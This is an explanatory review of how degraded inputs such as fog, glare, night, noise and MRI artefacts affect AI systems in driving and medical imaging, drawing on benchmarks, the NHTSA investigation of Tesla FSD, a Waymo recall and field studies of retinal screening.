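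Segmentation is scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over 19 classes. HRNet, then one of the best networks, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, the clear-weather street scenes it was trained on. On ACDC it scored 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night. RefineNet, an older network, scored higher than HRNet in all four conditions.

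Some of this loss comes from ACDC's different camera and streets rather than the weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on ACDC's own training images, its overall score on ACDC rose from 35.3 to 75.0, so the images evidently contained most of the information the network needed. Night remained the hardest condition, with a score of 65.3.

Each condition makes different classes harder to recognise, even for a network trained for that condition. DeepLabv3+, trained separately for each condition, scored 53.5 on people in fog, compared with 67.4 at night and 78.2 in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the fog result to distant people, who are small in the picture and have little contrast left. Traffic signs scored 54.4 at night and at least 71.7 in every other condition. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which makes them look alike.

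### Models that plan the path

An end-to-end driving model is trained as a single system to turn sensor data into a planned path. The usual test replays a recorded drive and compares the planned path with the human driver's. The two measures are the average distance between the paths, in metres, and the collision rate, which is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recording.

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested such planners on nuScenes recordings with six sensor corruptions. UniAD and VAD, two widely used camera-only planners, gave these results:

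| | UniAD distance | UniAD collisions | VAD distance | VAD collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 m | 0.13% | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| Darkness | 0.84 m | 0.35% | 0.77 m | 0.45% |
| Fog | 0.81 m | 0.56% | 0.75 m | 0.30% |
| Rain | 0.91 m | 0.59% | 0.81 m | 0.53% |
| Snow | 1.05 m | 0.69% | 1.11 m | 0.89% |
| Motion blur | 1.18 m | 1.18% | 0.96 m | 0.62% |

In fog, UniAD's path moved by only 15 centimetres on average, but its collision rate quadrupled. An average over thousands of frames doesn't show the few in which a small error matters. The small number of such frames is also a weakness of the test, since 0.13% of its 5,689 frames is about seven.

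Collision rates can stay low even when a planner has no camera images, because most recorded driving is so uneventful that a car can plan badly and hit nothing. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) replaced all the camera images of a planner called BridgeAD with blank ones, and the planner's collision rate rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. UniAD is a different planner, but its 1.18% collision rate with motion blur suggests that the blur took it more than halfway to the rate it would have without camera images.

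A planner's average distance can improve while its collision rate worsens. In *RoCA* (2025), a planner called SparseDrive-S had an average distance of 0.577 metres and a collision rate of 0.145% in low light. Retraining it on labelled low-light images reduced the distance to 0.547 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.228%.

Liao and colleagues also conclude that planners built on language models resist sensor corruption better. They rely on the ratio of corrupted to clean collision rates, which is lower for a planner that already collides often on clean input. In fog, the ratio is about 1 for OpenEMMA, a language-based planner they rebuilt for the test, and above 4 for UniAD, yet the two planners collide almost equally often, at 0.57% and 0.56%. OpenEMMA also receives five seconds of the car's own speed and steering history with a single front image, and fog hardly affects a plan that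 mostly continues what the car was already doing.

### Do vision-language models look at the road?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers hope that such models will both make driving decisions and explain them, but an explanation helps only if it is based on what the cameras show. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, which tests whether the models' explanations are based on the camera images.

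The benchmark has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about what is moving where, what will happen next, what the car should do and what it will do. Twelve models answered the questions in 17 settings: clean images, 15 types of corruption, and a black image that left only the question's text. Another language model graded the answers out of 100 against a written rubric.

GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean pictures, 75.4 with corrupted pictures and 73.2 with no pictures. Its small drop with corrupted pictures doesn't show that it is robust, because it scored almost as well without any pictures. People's scores on questions about the car's own behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the pictures were corrupted, so the corruptions did remove useful information.

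Some of these scores reward well-written explanations, so multiple-choice accuracy is a cleaner check. These are the results on perception questions, where guessing among three answers would give about 33%:

| Model | Clean pictures | No picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
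| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The models can guess because the questions contain clues to the answers. A question includes the camera and an object's position in its image, and objects in the same position usually move in the same direction. In the dataset that DriveBench takes its questions from, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight". Xie and colleagues balanced the answers better, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

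The last three models in the table, however, lost between 20 and 37 points without a picture, so their answers did depend on it. For these models, the share of the picture's contribution that corruption removes is a fairer measure of the damage than the drop in raw score. On graded perception answers, the larger Qwen2-VL scored 30.1 with clean pictures, 26.9 with corrupted ones and 17.7 with none. Clean pictures therefore added 12.4 points, and corruption removed 3.2 of them, about a quarter, although the raw score fell by only about a tenth.

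Xie and colleagues then mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points in darkness and 9 in fog, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 32 in snow. Some answers were now that the picture was too poor to judge. The models could often recognise a bad picture, but they answered as though it were good unless the question included the hint, which a car would have to supply itself.

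Newer models show a clearer effect on questions that require looking at the image. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters under simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. Many of those answers depend on knowing the rules. The models also scored only 45% to 56%, which is not far above guessing on questions with two to four options.

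On questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where they are, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.1% to 29.5% and Gemma4-E4B's from 38.0% to 29.8%. Fog lowered each score by less than three points. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving, fell from 50.0% to 45.1% in glare and to 43.6% with a partly covered lens. DriveFusionQA, also built for driving, scored slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Given the DriveBench results, this suggests that it may make little use of the images.

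Mammen and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In glare, Qwen3.5-9B's average gap between the two grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% in glare, while its accuracy fell by nearly 13 points.

### When the model's errors change what happens next

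The path tests above are open-loop, meaning the recording continues whatever the model plans. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, so each error changes the next image. If the car drifts towards the kerb in fog, its camera shows a view of the road that was rare in the training data, which makes another error more likely. But the car can also recover from an error, for example by missing a pedestrian at 60 metres but detecting her at 40 and still stopping, whereas a detection score counts the early miss in full.

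Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop test, has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes its driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway.

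This matters especially in bad weather, when slowing down or stopping may be the right thing to do. One version of the scoring rules multiplies the result by 0.7 for driving too slowly, the same penalty as for running a red light. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under those rules and 73.9 under the version that reports speed separately. By contrast, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A planner that froze in fog could therefore get a good comfort score.

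On clean images, open-loop and closed-loop results agree only in part. *Bridging Past and Future* lists both for several models. BridgeAD, UniAD, VAD and a simple baseline rank in the same order on both, with average open-loop distances of 0.71, 0.73, 0.91 and 3.64 metres and closed-loop driving scores of 50.1, 45.8, 42.4 and 18.1. But the planner TCP-traj has a higher driving score than all four, 59.9, even though its distance of 1.70 metres is more than twice UniAD's. TCP-traj learned partly from the internal signals of an expert driving program. This may help the car recover from its own mistakes, which replaying a recording does not test.

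A corruption's effect on perception scores also only partly predicts its effect on planned paths. Snow harms both perception and planning. Darkness halved BEVFormer's detection score in RoboBEV but raised UniAD's collision rate less than any other corruption did. Many of the objects a detector misses in the dark may be parked or far from the car's path, so missing them wouldn't change the plan.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tried to reduce these losses by adjusting a small part of each planner while it processed corrupted data. On nuScenes recordings, this recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and removed 30% of the rise in collisions. On NAVSIM, which simulates the planned path but does not let other traffic react to it, the same method recovered only 9% of the lost score. The two tests differ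 in their data as well as their scoring, but the results show that a large gain on replayed recordings need not carry over to a test that is closer to driving.

Few experiments connect a perception loss to its effect on driving. *Safety2Drive* (2025) tests detectors in simulated rain and fog, but separately from its safety tests of complete driving systems. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) comes closer. It replays each CARLA route with the camera corrupted, with the lidar corrupted and with both corrupted, each time for the whole route. If researchers also logged which objects the model missed on those routes, they could see which misses led to a crash.

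## What have crashes, investigations and recalls shown?

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in which a Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in glare, fog or dust. FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic signals, relying only on cameras to perceive the road. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA has counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal. Its main concern is that FSD warned drivers too late, or not at all, that visibility was too poor for its cameras.

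### From four crashes to nine

Carmakers in the US must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems to NHTSA. Four of these reports led NHTSA to begin its investigation with a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas. In each crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

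On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Malay Mail describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA learned of seven crashes from mandatory reports or the media and two from Tesla. It learned of none from owners, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints. The count therefore depends heavily on what Tesla finds in its own data.

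Tesla's cars have a degradation monitor, which checks whether the camera images are good enough to rely on. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the driver got no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Failing both to detect an object and to alert the driver in time is especially dangerous, because an earlier alert can let the driver avoid the crash, and a late one matters less if the car brakes on its own.

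NHTSA has also changed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Under the newer description, a system that can't drive in thick fog might not be defective if it recognised the fog and alerted the driver in time.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla's own analysis indicates that the update may have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns cover both the original and the updated monitor.

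There may well be more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also analysing six recent incidents that may be related. It asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and on eight in March 2026, according to Tesla's 2026 request of the same title. These may not all have involved poor visibility, but they suggest NHTSA has looked at many more incidents than the nine it has counted.

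### What NHTSA wants to know

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, a car may be able to clear some conditions itself, using its wipers for ordinary rain, its headlights for darkness and camera exposure adjustments for bright light. The investigation may therefore reveal little about ordinary rain or night driving, although night was the hardest condition for models tested on ACDC's real driving images.

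The definition also sets no threshold in metres. Fog counts as reduced visibility if it interferes with the system, so the same fog could count for one version of the software and not for another.

Other parts of the letter do ask for physical measurements. NHTSA wants the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify it in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The two distances can differ because a car may detect an object long before it can tell a stopped lorry from a road sign. NHTSA also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must give the known details, such as the visibility range or the density of the fog. If Tesla doesn't have these measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how and why it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

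NHTSA breaks the warning process into steps and asks how long each one takes:

- from the moment the fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or hand over control;
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres a second. If the system took three seconds to recognise a fog bank and another two to alert the driver, the car would travel about 145 metres before the driver was warned. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, since the driver would get no alert in those.

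Several of NHTSA's requests concern changes that may have weakened the warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It also asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in reduced visibility. Such changes can make the ride more comfortable but less safe, because a monitor that gives fewer false alarms may also miss more real fog. To check this, NHTSA requests the monitor's counts of correct and mistaken decisions, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in its training and test data.

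In the letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The statements are relevant because NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

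### Tesla's position and the photon-count claim

Tesla maintains that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Musk defended dropping radar in messages published by Electrek, whose *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) is openly critical of Tesla. He argued that cameras alone would be safer than cameras combined with the radar then available, but accepted that high-resolution radar would help.

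The article's title refers to an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek takes the document's name as a strong hint that Tesla's own analysis favoured radar, but a name is weak evidence, and Electrek admits that it does not know what the document contains.

Tesla's most specific technical claim is about glare. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera-based system. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could help, because ordinary processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But each cell in a camera sensor can record only so much light, and once it reaches that limit,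 no later processing can recover the detail. Even if the method worked perfectly against glare, it would not restore light from an object that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the camera.

Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. In July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting that included data captured in low visibility, and asked the agency to keep the marked material confidential. The following month, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that another of Tesla's responses had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it. In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks which cars and software versions use photon counting, what tests Tesla has run, and whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

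Tesla mainly uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the owner's manual warns that this check does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Many people put on sunglasses in low sun, so the check can be inactive when glare is impairing the front cameras.

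Tesla claims to have reduced this problem in FSD version 15, which it began releasing to some drivers in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla promises more reliable monitoring of drivers wearing hats and sunglasses, but also less strict monitoring in the faster driving modes. In the notes, Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but this overall figure doesn't show how much FSD has improved in fog or glare.

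The case appears to still be open. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and the details of each crash. The extension did not cover the question about detection distances. Digital Trends, writing after a crash on 13 October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step and mentions no recall or closure. NHTSA has so far said only that its evidence raises concerns, and an engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect.

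### Waymo's flooded road

In 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless cars, recalled 3,791 of its driving systems over a different kind of failure. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going.

In this case the car detected the flood water, which is a hazard in the scene rather than an image corruption, but it slowed down instead of stopping. Slowing down is sensible in fog because it gives the system more time to detect what is ahead, but it does not make deep water passable. The public report gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the software's assessment of the water was too uncertain to trigger a stop or whether the software had no suitable rule for stopping. Better sensors might have helped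 with the first problem but not the second.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Four days later, its safety board decided to issue a recall. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described the permanent remedy as still under development. The interim measure makes a car less likely to encounter a flood but does not change what it does if it encounters one unexpectedly.

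Waymo owns every affected car, so it could restrict all of them within a day and confirm that it had done so. By contrast, NHTSA was still trying to find out which Teslas had the updated monitor almost two years after work on it began. A better alert might have prevented some of the Tesla crashes, but a Waymo car has no driver to warn and must choose a safe action itself.

### The missing mileage

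None of these cases shows how much fog or glare raises the risk of a crash, because a crash count means little without the distance driven in the same conditions. The comparison needs four numbers:

Relative risk = (crashes in poor visibility / miles in poor visibility) / (crashes in good visibility / miles in good visibility)

The same nine crashes in poor visibility can support opposite conclusions about its risk, depending on how much of the driving was done in it. In an invented example, a fleet drives a billion miles and has nine crashes in poor visibility and 300 in good visibility. If 1% of its miles are in poor visibility, its crash rate there is about three times its rate in good visibility. If 5% are, its crash rate there is only a little over half its rate in good visibility.

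Companies rarely publish mileage by weather or light. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. Even a complete answer would therefore leave out mileage in poor visibility, the figure that matters most here. The count of 3.2 million vehicles can't replace it, because it includes every car in the US that has ever had FSD activated, whether the owner used it daily or tried it once.

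Crash counts also leave out failures that drivers correct. If FSD misses a stopped car in fog and the driver brakes in time, no crash is counted, so nine crashes could reflect far more missed objects. But a person driving without FSD might have crashed in the same glare. To learn whether FSD made these journeys more dangerous, investigators would need crash rates for ordinary drivers on similar roads in similar conditions.

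Secrecy makes the individual crashes hard to study as well. In a case brought by the *Washington Post*, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions qualify as confidential, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). Without the narratives, outside researchers may be unable to tell whether fog played a part in a crash. They also need the version data to compare crashes before and after an update. The judge did not accept that NHTSA had shown harm from releasing data on the operational design domain, so some information about driving conditions may yet become public. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn about such fatal crashes from redacted federal records.

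Tests on a closed track avoid the mileage problem because testers set the rain or light themselves and count every run, including those in which the car stops in time. They can also repeat each run in clear conditions with the same car, speed and target. These tests can measure how much later a car brakes in fog, but estimating how many crashes the delay causes would still require knowing how often people drive in fog that thick.

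## What happens to medical AI when images are poor?

When an image is poor, a medical model can give a wrong answer or, if it has a quality check, refuse to answer. Both can harm patients. A wrong answer may leave a disease undetected, and a refusal may send a healthy person on a long journey to a specialist or leave a sick person without an examination. Retinal screening has given researchers a rare chance to observe these problems in working clinics. For MRI and several other kinds of imaging, they still rely heavily on simulated corruptions.

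### How each kind of image degrades

An MRI scan often takes several minutes, and patients move during it. The scanner fills a grid of spatial frequencies, called k-space, line by line, so a movement partway through makes some lines inconsistent with the others. Regular movements such as breathing can therefore produce blur and faint, displaced copies of the body, called ghosts. Another common fault is a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image that is unrelated to the tissue.

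Hospitals deliberately accept more noise in CT images to limit patients' exposure to X-rays, which slightly raise the risk of cancer. They use as low a dose as they can, so fewer photons reach the detector. The relative noise is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of photons, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. The noise is worst behind thick bone, such as in the shoulders, where it can form streaks. Faint lesions are the hardest to see through the noise because they have little contrast. Many scanners now use AI to reconstruct cleaner images from low-dose data.

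A retinal camera lights and photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. A narrow pupil darkens the picture, and a cataract, which clouds the eye's lens, blurs it. Bright rooms narrow the pupil unless staff widen it with eye drops. Poor photographs are common. According to *Reproduction study using public data*, only about 75% of the images in one large public collection are thought to be gradable, meaning clear enough for someone to judge whether disease is present.

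Pathology slides can vary widely in colour without being poor images. Laboratories usually stain tissue with one dye that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and another that turns most other material pink. The exact colours depend on the thickness of the slice, the batch of dye and how long the tissue spends in it. Two scanners can also produce different colours from the same slide because their lamps, lenses and colour processing differ. Pathologists easily adjust to these differences, but if most of the cancer slides in a model's training data came from one laboratory, the model may have learned to treat a certain shade of pink as a sign of cancer. It can then fail on sharp images of slides from other laboratories.

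In endoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the body, so fast movements blur the video, and blood, bubbles or fluid can cover the lens. Cutting tissue with heat also produces smoke, which looks like fog but doesn't fit the standard fog model well because it is patchy and the light source beside the camera makes nearby smoke glow. The doctor can wash the lens or wait for the smoke to clear. But a polyp may be in view for only a second or two, and if those frames are blurred, the doctor and the model may both miss it without any sign that they did.

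### Google's retinal system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is diabetes-related damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's model detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

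For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months.

The system did not grade images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If each patient had one photograph per eye, a 20% rejection rate would affect between 20% and 40% of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's images were rejected.

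At first, when the system rejected an image, the patient was automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images. They were especially frustrated when they believed the image showed no disease and the referral was unnecessary.

The nurses may often have been right, but there was a reason for the system to reject unclear images. A partly dark photograph can show that a patient has retinopathy, because one clear sign of damage is sufficient, but it cannot show that the patient is healthy, because the damage may be in the dark part. A specialist who also has the patient's medical records can sometimes settle the question without another visit. Beede describes how the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable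 images and records before anyone had to travel. This made a refusal less of a burden for patients without requiring a change to the model or its threshold.

Referring patients to a specialist protects them only if they attend the appointment. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which only 22% of young people with diabetes completed an eye examination after an ordinary referral, while everyone who was offered AI screening on the spot completed one. Suppose 100 patients have serious retinopathy, and a system detects 73 cases but does not grade 20 other patients, who are referred instead. If all 20 see a specialist who makes the right diagnosis, the programme finds 93 cases. If only 22% of them go, it finds about 77, even though the model's accuracy is the same. This is only an illustration, because the trial involved young people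 rather than Thai adults.

### Later results from retinal screening

Two years later, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) published the main accuracy results from Thailand in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. They analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The regional specialists who checked every image had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

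These good results are consistent with the earlier complaints, because a system can be very accurate on the images it accepts and still refuse many others. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, so it does not show how well the system would serve everyone who comes for screening. Staff referred 31.5% of the patients for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so the share referred only because of a bad picture was at most 31.5%. Retinal Physician gives the share of rejected images in this study as 8% to 39%, and such a wide range suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal.

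Refusals on this scale also occur outside Google's system. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 11.6% of images from ten primary care centres were too poor for a diagnosis. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that two eye doctors accepted 74.7% and 76.7% of handheld photographs from a community programme. The standard also varies with the grader, so a quality check that agrees with one clinician will sometimes disagree with another. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, three levels of grader accepted 89.4%, 80.5% and 82.8% of nearly the same number of images.

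The largest recent test is reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), in which Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. They treated refusals differently, counting a result as positive if the system found signs of disease, could not assess the image or failed for technical reasons. In the service they envisage, every positive result would go to a human grader, much as in the revised Thai procedure, so a refusal would take up staff time before the patient had to make any journey.

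Under this rule, the systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most severe form. But a system that refused every image would score 100%, so the sensitivity means little without the false positive rate. Among people with no visible retinopathy, that rate ranged from 4.3% for one system to 61.4% for another. These false positives include both refused images and mistaken findings of disease. London's staff dilate every patient's pupils before photographing them, so clinics that don't will probably get more unusable images.

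Google has since announced plans with Thailand's health ministry to bring its model into public hospitals, which may have very different equipment. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models from the national screening programme in 2015 and 2017, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

### Simulated corruptions of medical images

Simulated tests can cover far more conditions than a field study. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a benchmark that applies seven corruptions at five severities to blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sections of the retina. The corruptions are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixelation. The benchmark measures classification error against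 known labels, so it tests whether a model gives the right answer.

Five models took the test. Four were existing vision-language models, and the fifth, RobustMedCLIP, was one of these after further training on a tenth of the clean training images. Here is RobustMedCLIP's accuracy:

| Images | Clean | Average corrupted | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 80.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% (impulse noise) |
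| OCT | 67.7% | 48.2% | 28.3% (pixelation) |
| Chest X-rays | 60.9% | 50.8% | 43.0% (both kinds of noise) |
| Retinal photographs | 79.4% | 71.6% | 46.6% (impulse noise) |
| Mammograms | 60.7% | 60.6% | 59.8% (contrast) |

Impulse noise replaces random pixels with extreme values. It left the model almost unable to tell eight types of blood cell apart, a task that depends on fine detail.

The apparent robustness in the mammogram result is almost certainly illusory, because RobustMedCLIP seems to have given nearly every image the same answer. Another model, UniMedCLIP, scored exactly 39.57% on clean mammograms and under all seven corruptions, which suggests that it gave every image the same answer. Always giving the opposite answer would score 60.43%, practically the same as RobustMedCLIP. Like the driving model that always answered "going ahead", a model that gives every image the same answer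 can't lose accuracy when the images get worse.

The same problem affects the retinal photographs. One model scored about 79% and another about 21%, and corruption hardly changed either score. These results would be expected if the first model called nearly every eye abnormal and the second called nearly every eye normal. Constant answers are a simpler explanation than the one *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* suggests, which is that anatomical context may protect models from corruption in these images. Constant answers also distort the corruption error, which here uses CLIP as its baseline instead of AlexNet. BioMedCLIP's corruption error on these photographs is 372%, even though corruption barely lowered its accuracy, because it was already wrong on 79% of the clean images.

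The same paper also tests the models on *MedMNIST-C*, an earlier benchmark that it criticises for using low-resolution images. *MedMNIST-C* has corruptions designed for each kind of imaging, but these results cover only the seven general ones, so they exclude air bubbles and stain deposits. On the benchmark's chest X-rays, impulse noise reduced RobustMedCLIP's accuracy from 87.0% to 37.8%. Random guessing would average 50%, because the only possible answers were pneumonia or no pneumonia. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model missed sick patients or raised false alarms, which a hospital would need to know.

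Neither set of results covers CT, MRI or endoscopy, and the severities, like those of ImageNet-C, are only numbers from 1 to 5.

### MRI artefacts in 3D models

Developers now train large 3D models on unlabelled scans and use them as the basis for many medical tasks. Such a model, called an encoder, turns each scan into a list of numbers, from which a smaller model can predict a diagnosis. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, tested whether these numbers remain stable when the scan is degraded. They took brain scans of 95 patients with tumours, each with four types of MRI image, and applied each of seven artefacts at five settings. They then fed the resulting 13,300 corrupted volumes to five encoders.

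Mielcarz and colleagues simulate ghosting by multiplying every third line of k-space by a factor α below 1. Because the change repeats every three lines, it creates two extra copies of the head, each shifted by a third of the image's width. The main image keeps (2 + α)/3 of its original brightness, and each copy has (1 − α)/3 of it. Each copy is therefore about 11% as bright as the main image at the mildest setting (α = 0.70) and about 22% as bright at the strongest (α = 0.45). They don't claim to simulate real movement, in which the head also turns and shifts during the scan.

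To compare the encoder's output before and after corruption, they used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds the numbers for one clean scan, and the same row of Y holds those for its corrupted version, with each table's average row subtracted from all its rows. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that corruption preserves which patients' scans the encoder represents as similar and which as different. A value near 0 means that corruption has scrambled these relationships.

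The encoders differed greatly in stability. 3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the most stable overall. BrainIAC, trained only on brain MRI, was the least stable, and its CKA approached zero for the artefacts that affect k-space. NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million volumes, was stable under ghosting but very unstable under k-space spikes, so a larger training set evidently does not guarantee stability. But the encoders also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't show that training on many organs made 3DINO more stable.

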